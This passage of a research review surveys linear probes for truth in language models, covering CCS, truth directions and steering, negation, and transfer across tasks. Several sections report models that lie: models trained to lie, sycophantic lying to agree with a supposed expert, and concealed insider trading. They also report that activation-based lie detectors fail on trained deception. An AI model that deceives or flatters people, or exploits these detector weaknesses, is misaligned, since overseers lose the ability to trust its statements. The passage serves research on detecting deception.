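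Levinstein and Herrmann found the same weakness without deliberately adding a distraction. They ran CCS on LLaMA-30B with factual sentences and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%, close to the minimum. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave the original sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and their negations less than 0.04. The probe was detecting the word "not", even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages as Burns and colleagues did.

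*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the faulty assumption in CCS, which is that knowledge will be the most prominent feature left once the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". It proposes a different normalisation to remove distracting features first. This may help on particular datasets, but researchers still have to show that the remaining feature is knowledge.

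A recent extension applies CCS to stereotypes. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, pair harmful statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" with safe ones such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They add "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four probabilities, and check whether these fit together. Their contradiction index is

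$$p(\text{safe, yes})\,p(\text{harmful, yes}) + p(\text{safe, no})\,p(\text{harmful, no})$$

One measure is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the probe's acceptance of the safe statement with its rejection of the harmful one.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models. In the larger ones, rewording the pairs changed the two measures by only 0.07 and 0.03 on average, while replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed them by 0.32 and 0.27. This is good evidence that the probe responded to the meaning of the negation, but much weaker evidence about what the models represent as true, because a signal for offensiveness would separate these pairs as well as a signal for truth would.

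### Finding and editing a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark went back to labelled statements and tested whether the model uses the signal that a probe finds. They first used activation patching to find where in the model to look. This means copying an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes.

Their prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE and FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second version replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the last statement true. They ran the Toronto version and stored the residual stream at every layer and token position. Then they ran the Chicago version repeatedly, each time replacing one activation with the stored activation from the same layer and position, and measured how far the model's preference moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

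In Llama-2-13B, patching activations had a large effect in three places: the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the end of the prompt. Patching at the city's name probably changed which city the model was processing, and patching at the end of the prompt changed an answer the model had already computed. At the statement's last word and full stop, the model has processed the whole statement but not the words that ask for a verdict, so Marks and Tegmark inferred that these activations store whether the statement is true. Patching cannot prove this, because it copies everything that differs between the two versions at that point. The pattern was also less regular in Llama-2-70B, where it appeared for cities but not for translations.

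The activations at the full stop differed with model size. In Llama-2-7B, activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, they separated in the same direction for both. This would be expected if larger models form a more general signal for truth, although three models from one family are limited evidence.

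Marks and Tegmark then compared logistic probes with the difference of means. A two-dimensional example shows why the better classifier can be the worse direction for editing. Suppose truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature moves it by a varying amount $c$ along (1, 1). The activation is then $(\pm 1 + c,\; c)$. A logistic probe will settle on the direction (1, −1), because $c$ cancels out of the dot product and leaves exactly ±1. The difference of means is (2, 0), which makes mistakes when $c$ is large but points exactly the way truth moves the activation. The difference of means is therefore the better vector to add when the goal is to change whether the model represents a statement as true.

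They did this with prompts in which the model had to judge statements about Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE. They added the vector to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, scaling it so that, as measured by the probe, it would move the average false statement to the average true one. They scored each edit by how much of the gap between the model's verdicts on true and false statements it closed. If the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, an edit that raises the average for false statements to +0.42 scores 1.02/1.2 = 0.85.

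| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

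A direction built only from statements about cities almost completely reversed the 13B model's true-or-false judgments about Spanish vocabulary. This is stronger evidence for a truth direction than any earlier probing result. Across all the true-or-false training sets, the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, though its advantage was much smaller in the 70B model.

The third row of the table is a reason for caution. Its direction came from the control texts, which state no facts, yet it closed about 70% of the gap for false statements. In the 70B model, it did better on these statements than three of the four difference-of-means directions built from truth labels. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and suggest it happens because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the plain translations. The direction worked much less well for making true statements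 look false, especially in the 70B model (0.27 against 0.95), so likelihood cannot account for the whole effect. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where that correlation is reversed, would better distinguish truth from likelihood as the explanation.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe on a model's activations can get a question right when the model itself answers wrongly. This does not necessarily mean that the model lied. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the output of a linear probe was "no". GPT-J's accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

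| | BoolQ (search questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (factual claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. They used "deception" only for cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and they stress that the term does not imply intention. These cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. More often, the model was confidently wrong and the probe was uncertain, which they call "confabulation". In other cases, the model and the probe did well on different questions, so averaging their predictions could work better than using either alone.

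Many cases of "deception" appeared only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident errors. The model's answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, so the prompt may have failed to draw out what the model could do. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and think a better one probably exists for CREAK. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from thousands of labelled examples while the model had none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

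These models had no evident reason to deceive. To test detectors on real lies, researchers need models that demonstrably believe one thing and say another. *Did you lie?* describes 13 reasoning models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did sharply worse when the lying came from training. A probe that reads truth well in a cooperative model may therefore fail on a deceptive one, where people would most want to use it.

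### Statements that are neither true nor false

All the probes described so far must place every statement somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that a difference-of-means probe can therefore give a confident score to "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", which names two places that do not exist, and to the unfinished "Boston is in".

They built three datasets, on cities, word definitions and medicines, that include a "neither" class. The cities dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 "neither" statements, which use invented names. They trained three probes, each of which separates one class (true, false or "neither") from the rest. The probes don't have to use the last token. Training first finds the tokens that best distinguish a class, keeps those in the part of the statement that completes the claim (such as "Latvia" in "The city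 of Riga is in Latvia"), and then fits an ordinary linear classifier to them.

The method also abstains when the evidence is weak. For each candidate label $y$, it computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \big(p_y - \max_{i \neq y} p_i\big)\Big)$$

which is low if $y$ is clearly ahead of the other two labels. It then compares this score with a cutoff that 90% of correctly labelled statements in a separate sample fall below. Suppose the cutoff is 0.4. Probabilities of 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for "neither" give "true" a score of 0.25 and the others at least 0.75, so the probe answers "true". Probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give no label a score below 0.4, and the probe abstains. The 90% figure holds only for new statements that resemble the sample.

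Across 16 open models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a third signal distinct from those for true and false. They also found that the signals for true and false were not always symmetric, which is evidence against treating truth as a single scale from false to true. A linear probe may not be enough for some models post-trained with human feedback or distilled from a larger model.

The "neither" class probably doesn't capture a model's lack of knowledge in general. The activations could reflect only that "Yabury" is an unfamiliar string, without any assessment of the claim. A probe that labels claims about invented names "neither" may still confidently classify a claim about a real city, such as Bissau, as true or false when the model never learned which country the city is in. Such cases matter more than invented names to anyone checking a model's factual claims.

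### Typos and rewording

A probe that detects truth should give similar scores to statements with the same meaning. Azaria and Mitchell's probe on OPT-6.7b gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.71 when they misspelled his surname and to 0.05 when they called him a "basketeer", a rare synonym.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests this systematically and finds that typos and rewording make true and false statements harder to separate. It concludes that what probes detect depends on superficial resemblance. One of its probes is Azaria and Mitchell's network, trained this time on a mix of all topics.

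This drop in accuracy has two possible explanations. The model may not represent a fact when the wording is unfamiliar, in which case no probe could detect it. Or it may represent the fact in a slightly different way that the probe was not trained to detect. The study chose the best layer for each probe using the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones, so some of the drop could occur because that layer is not the best for them. Training a probe on altered statements as well would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, accuracy on tidy sentences overstates how well a probe would work on ordinary writing.

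### Why a truth direction might form

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token, without labels marking which sentences are true, so a truth direction in its activations needs an explanation.

Azaria and Mitchell suggested that knowing whether a statement is true helps a model predict the text that follows. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this an old misconception, whereas after the correct version it may move on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, implemented a related idea in a single-layer transformer. In its training data, true statements tend to occur with true ones and false statements with false ones.

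Training a model to predict text can reward it for checking whether statements are true, even if nobody has labelled them. Suppose, as a simplified case, that half of all documents contain only true statements and half only false ones. A model that has learned every fact but ignores the earlier statements in a document can at best give the next statement's true ending a probability of one half. A model that checks an earlier statement against those facts can identify the kind of document and predict the next statement far better.

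A model needs to know facts before it can check anything against them, and the small transformer learned in that order. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later began to separate true from false along a direction in its activations, which then lowered its prediction error. Ravfogel and colleagues report corroborating evidence from pretrained language models. The toy model shows that truth directions can arise this way, but not that they usually do in large models, whose training data mix truth and error far less neatly.

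*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers a different account, the "persona hypothesis", in which models group writers with shared features into personas and use the persona to predict whether a statement will be true. An encyclopedia and a scientific journal might belong to one persona and a conspiracy forum to another. The model can then predict accurate statements from the first group even on subjects it has not seen that group discuss. The paper reports supporting evidence from language models and an artificial setting.

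The two accounts are compatible, since both depend on reliable text clustering together, but they differ on what a probe would detect. If the signal follows the persona, the probe should classify errors typical of reliable sources as true, and it should be less accurate when the same persona gives both right and wrong answers. The lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested performed especially poorly in that second situation. This is consistent with the persona hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

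### Is the signal a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even an accurate probe may not detect what a model believes. They imagine someone who predicts share prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. By reversing the advice, the forecaster makes very accurate predictions that depend entirely on what the uncle says but are the opposite of what he thinks. A probe is similar to the forecaster because it is trained to match the labels using any information in the activations that helps.

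They add that researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and in those statements truth is hard to separate from other properties, such as being easy to verify. The difference would appear on disputed questions, where people would most like to use a probe but nobody can check its answers. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) needs no labels, but it does not solve this problem. The probabilities of "this is true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to one, so CCS would accept that property too.

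Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a signal to count as a representation of truth. The signal must carry information about truth, the model must use the signal, and it must be possible for the signal to be wrong. Probe accuracy is evidence only about the first condition. The reversed forecasts in the uncle example fail the second, because the uncle never uses them and buys shares according to his own forecasts.

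Marks and Tegmark's intervention is the best evidence that the model uses the signal, because their vectors changed its verdicts. This evidence is only partial, because a direction that tracks the likelihood of text had much of the same effect, and the model gave all its verdicts in answer to an explicit question about truth. Tasks that never mention truth would provide better evidence. If an intervention that made the model treat "Toronto is in Canada" as false also changed its advice on which currency to take to Toronto, it would be much more natural to call the signal a belief.

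Some critics hold that language models cannot have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", which combine words by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a model which only predicts sequences can contain knowledge the way an encyclopedia does, but does not judge anything to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the critics confuse the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, so whether a given model does it is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a model trained to predict the next word may still represent the world, and that memorisation and shallow shortcuts cannot explain everything language models do.

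The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues supports the reply, since it learned to separate true from false while training only on prediction. The comparison with an encyclopedia also fails on the condition that a belief must be used. Unlike an encyclopedia, a model might use what it stores to compute something else, and experiments can test whether it does. These points refute the claim that beliefs are impossible in principle, but they do not show that any particular probe has found a belief.

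Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad turn this kind of requirement into five tests. A probe should be accurate on new statements, work across topics and phrasings, and avoid verdicts on statements that have no truth value. Moving activations along the probe's direction should change answers about truth predictably, without affecting unrelated words. A probe could pass all five tests without meeting Harding's third condition, which would require cases where the model has a false belief, the probe detects it, and the model acts on it. Standard probe training makes such cases harder to find because a probe that correctly reports a model's false belief is marked wrong.

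## Transfer tests: do truth probes work on new tasks?

A useful truth probe has to transfer, meaning that it works on material unlike its training data. Researchers test this by training a probe on one dataset and scoring it, unchanged, on another. The results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. Some researchers conclude that a model has one general truth direction, while others conclude that it has a separate direction for each kind of task.

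### Negation

In one of the simplest transfer tests, Levinstein and Herrmann trained truth probes on plain factual sentences and tested them on sentences with "not". Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to Azizian and colleagues.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, offered a geometric explanation. In their model, truth moves an activation along two directions at once. The general direction $t_G$ works the same way in every sentence, while the polarity direction $t_P$ reverses when the sentence is negated:

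$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the same method to a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

The formula shows when a probe will fail on negation. True and false affirmative statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, and a difference-of-means probe trained on them uses that vector as its direction. True and false negated statements differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. On negated statements, the probe therefore scores the true ones higher than the false ones by an average of

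$$2(t_G+t_P)\cdot 2(t_G-t_P) = 4\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

If $t_G$ has length 2 and $t_P$ has length 1, the gap is +12 and the probe transfers. If the lengths are equal, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

Training on affirmative and negated statements together makes the $t_P$ terms cancel, which leaves only $t_G$. This fits a result from Marks and Tegmark, who trained difference-of-means probes on affirmative and negated sentences about cities. The probes then classified negated statements about Spanish translations as true or false with 96% accuracy in Llama-2-13B and 99% in Llama-2-70B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording of the same sentences got 50%, so the probes were not relying on word patterns. They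 were not relying on likelihood either, because the true sentences in that test set are usually less likely than the false ones.

Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that their relative strength changes across layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the only layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explains about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explains more than $t_P$, whose share is falling.

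Probe scores change across layers in the same way. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain city statements separates true from false almost perfectly on new plain statements, but its AUROC on negated ones is close to 0. Anyone who probes only one of these early layers could therefore mistake polarity for truth. In the middle layers, the probe begins to work on both kinds of statement. The account by Bürger and colleagues seems correct for layer 12, but it describes a middle stage of processing rather than a lasting property of the model.

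Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The choice of probe made little difference except in the weakest models.

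The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and the formula predicts poor transfer. The choice of layer could therefore explain the failures on two topics in that model, and a test a few layers later might have succeeded.

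### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether a probe for simple facts works on statements that take more steps to check. They built nine tasks, six about cities and three about arithmetic (some examples here are shortened):

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | Paris is not in Australia. |
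| F2 | Combine two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Count twice over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
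| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early or middle layers, while those for F4, F5 and arithmetic improved only in later layers. F3 behaves like the simple tasks, probably because the model can check each of the two cities separately without counting.

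Probes transferred poorly when the model had to count. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but along a direction that the F3 probe missed. Shortening the list from five cities to three barely made the task easier to probe, so the difficulty seems to be counting itself. The pattern was similar for arithmetic, where a probe trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3.

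These results do not show that the model represents truth differently for hard statements. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' own answers, and models of this size (2 to 9 billion parameters) may not have computed whether a three-step equation is correct by the time they reach its last token. If so, the activations held no information about correctness for the probe to detect. Harder statements are also longer, which could affect the activations in other ways.

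The prompt also affects transfer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions learned from the two versions were nearly at right angles, and a probe trained on bare statements did much worse on prompted ones at certain layers. But the prompt improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on A1 scored an average of 0.96 on F0 to F2 with bare statements and 1.0 with the prompt. A probe trained on A2 transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with the prompt.

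A likely reason is that the model's activations at "Answer:" encode its upcoming "yes" or "no", which is the same for facts and sums. Two controls support this. When the word "Answer" was removed, the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. When "Answer:" was kept but a nonsense sentence replaced the question, transfer did not improve. A probe trained on prompted statements may therefore detect the model's upcoming answer, which makes it less useful for detecting answers that contradict information the model represents internally. The benefit varied between model families. In the Gemma models, it appeared mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

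### The case for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues make the broadest case against a single truth direction. They probed for output correctness on seven datasets covering general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), and arithmetic and word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). They report results mainly for Qwen 2.5 7B and found similar results in Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

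Probes transferred between the three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, especially for biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the similarity between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7. More similar probes transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

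Their paper's title calls these directions orthogonal, which overstates the evidence. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.4 would indicate a good deal of shared structure.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few coordinates of the activation as possible. Probes for most pairs of datasets shared less than 15% of their coordinates, while those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared over 30%. Low overlap is weaker evidence of different signals than it seems, because two probes could use different coordinates to read the same signal. When several coordinates carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe keeps one and drops the others, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences between datasets.

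Their best evidence comes from leaving the target task out of training. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Searching for the best weighted combination of the six individual probes did not close the gap, nor did a more flexible system of 16 small neural networks with a component that chose between them.

Probes still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on tasks they had not seen. With ordinary cutoffs, they accepted an average of 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. Azizian and colleagues then tried to guarantee that a probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers. Their most cautious method reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

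Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with multiple-choice questions in *Correctness Is a Direction*. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, then averaged these differences to get a direction. They answered new questions by choosing the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. They compared the directions from ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No cosine similarity between directions exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

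They then used the ARC direction on other tasks. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option that the model considers most probable:

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
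| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models have separate directions for factual correctness, coherence and what they call calibrated truthfulness. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA are both imperfect tests of this claim. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most natural continuation of a passage, so there is no obvious reason a truth direction would help. A direction built from TruthfulQA can reflect surface cues in that dataset's answers, so part of its advantage of about 25 to 37 points over the ARC direction may be unrelated to truth.

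The table also shows that a direction can transfer to another task despite a low cosine. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised biology accuracy by 20 points. The biology direction produced no gain on biology. It was probably mostly noise, because MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 examples per subject for building a direction, so a low cosine with it is uninformative.

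### The case for shared structure

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that probes failed to transfer because researchers trained them on too few datasets. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, trained on 41 of them, and tested on eight datasets from three other types: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. Average accuracy for Llama-2-7B, in per cent, depended heavily on the training data:

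| Training data | Logistic probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets of other task types | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same, plus other datasets of the target's type | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| The same, plus the target dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 |

The first logistic probe scored 82% on TruthfulQA itself, so nearly everything it had learned was specific to that dataset. Training on many datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar task types by 15 to 20 points. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered far more than their size. Accuracy was higher in two other models, at 73.9% for Llama-2-13B and 77.1% for Mistral-7B with the difference of means.

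This is good evidence for a signal that works across tasks, though the signal is not strong. Asking Llama-2-7B whether an answer was correct already gave 64.8%, so the probe added about six points. Some of the signal may also come from the false answers, which Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write for several datasets. A probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's text in the training data and use the same cue in the test data.

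Liu and colleagues' result conflicts less with that of Azizian and colleagues than the titles suggest. Both found that leaving the target out of the training data lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues had about seven times as many training datasets, and took their activations from selected attention heads, which worked at least three points better than the residual stream. They also mostly used answers supplied to the model, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, which are harder to judge because the model often classifies its own mistakes as correct.

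Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple true and false sentences about the six topics, then tested them on other tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes did better than chance on sentences joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions from MMLU, on TriviaQA, and on summaries and questions whose answers depend on a supplied text. On MMLU, they generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that exam questions don't have a separate truth direction. Wrong examples earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes responded to the truth of the final answer rather than that of the whole prompt.

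Bao and colleagues trained a probe on sentences about animals, cities and chemical symbols, then used it to filter the model's answers to TriviaQA questions. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the full set, and 64.1% of those were correct. The probe did transfer to the new task, but these figures imply that it kept about 65% of the wrong answers along with 93% of the right ones.

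### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in several domains, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain can pick up a mixture of these, so a general direction may exist even if the probe fails in other domains.

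To test this, they built a dataset called FLEED, after its five types of truth: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional.

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
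| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Ethical | The correct verdict on a described action | The opposite verdict |

The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 1,200 statements for each type except ethics, then removed poor ones by hand. For ethics, they took 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. Some false versions add "not" and others change a number or a name, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting negation alone.

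They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, recorded its answers, and asked again, adding a message in which a supposed expert stated an answer. An example counts as a lie if the model abandons its first answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest example, the expert prefers the model's first answer. The model agrees with the expert in both, so a probe cannot distinguish them by detecting agreement.

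The second dataset, called expectation-inverted, begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies because they go against the user's instruction, and false statements count as honest.

In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five FLEED types worked well on the others, and the one trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the FLEED probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. Transfer in the opposite direction failed too. The probe trained on the expectation-inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on FLEED, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

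On the expectation-inverted dataset, a perfect detector of literal truth would score close to 0, and a perfect detector of compliance with the instruction would score close to 1. The FLEED probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither. The request to play a dishonest person must have changed the activations enough to disrupt probes that work almost perfectly on ordinary statements. This disruption occurs whether or not a true statement counts as a "lie" in this setting.

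The sycophancy result is more worrying because sycophancy is common in real use. But some of these answers may not be lies, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in the subject may have changed its assessment of which answer is true. A truth probe should then treat the new answer as true. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was unsure or had been wrong, as we would expect if it were deferring sincerely. Ying and colleagues got similar results after keeping only questions that the model had first answered confidently, or only those it had answered correctly. This makes sincere deference a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

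Finally, they trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe, including on both kinds of lie. A single direction can therefore separate all these examples, even though training on one dataset never produced it.

### A better way to compare directions

The FLEED probes transfer well even though the ordinary cosine between most of their directions was near zero. Ying and colleagues explain this by how activations vary. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining directions without affecting their scores, but the ordinary cosine weights all directions equally, so these differences still lower it.

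They therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Take two probes with directions $w_A = (1, 1)$ and $w_B = (1, -1)$. Their ordinary cosine is 0. Suppose that the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Then

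$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{100 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{100+1}\,\sqrt{100+1}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

The probes disagree only about the second coordinate, which barely changes from one statement to the next, so they give nearly the same scores.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate with it must also classify the domain well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on the test domain, and therefore labels, so it cannot predict whether a probe will work in a domain without them.

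Even so, it removes one of the main arguments for separate truth directions. Azizian, Armstrong, Poulis and their colleagues all used ordinary cosines, which can be low even when transfer is nearly perfect. The transfer failures they measured still stand. Researchers still disagree about how much domains share, and whether a probe can find the shared part without examples from the domain where it will be used.

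### Removing directions to see what remains

To look for general and specific directions, Ying and colleagues next trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, were each accurate in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on examples of concealed insider trading.

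They then removed the directions that worked for several domains and trained new probes, each on a single domain. Most of these probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. This is direct evidence that domain-specific directions also exist. Ordinary training had hidden them because the shared directions worked so well.

A second test used LEACE, a concept-erasure method that edits activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen label. Ying and colleagues erased the truth label for one FLEED type and retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes remained almost perfect in their own domains and, as expected, fell to chance on the erased type. They still transferred to some of the remaining domains, but which ones depended on the type that had been erased.

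The uneven transfer after erasure fits the idea that overlapping groups of domains share directions. If all domains relied on the same few directions to the same degree, erasing one type of truth should have affected transfer to the rest about equally. The fact that some transfer survives is less informative, because LEACE needs to remove only one direction for a label with two values, and other domains could easily remain readable through the directions left in place. When Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model of shared directions to their results, it gave the most weight to groups of three to six domains.

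### Base models and chat models

Post-training seems to make a model's internal representations of sycophantic lies less similar to those of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four FLEED types other than ethics and tested them on sycophantic lies in base models and the chat models made from them. The AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model for Llama-70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama-8B.

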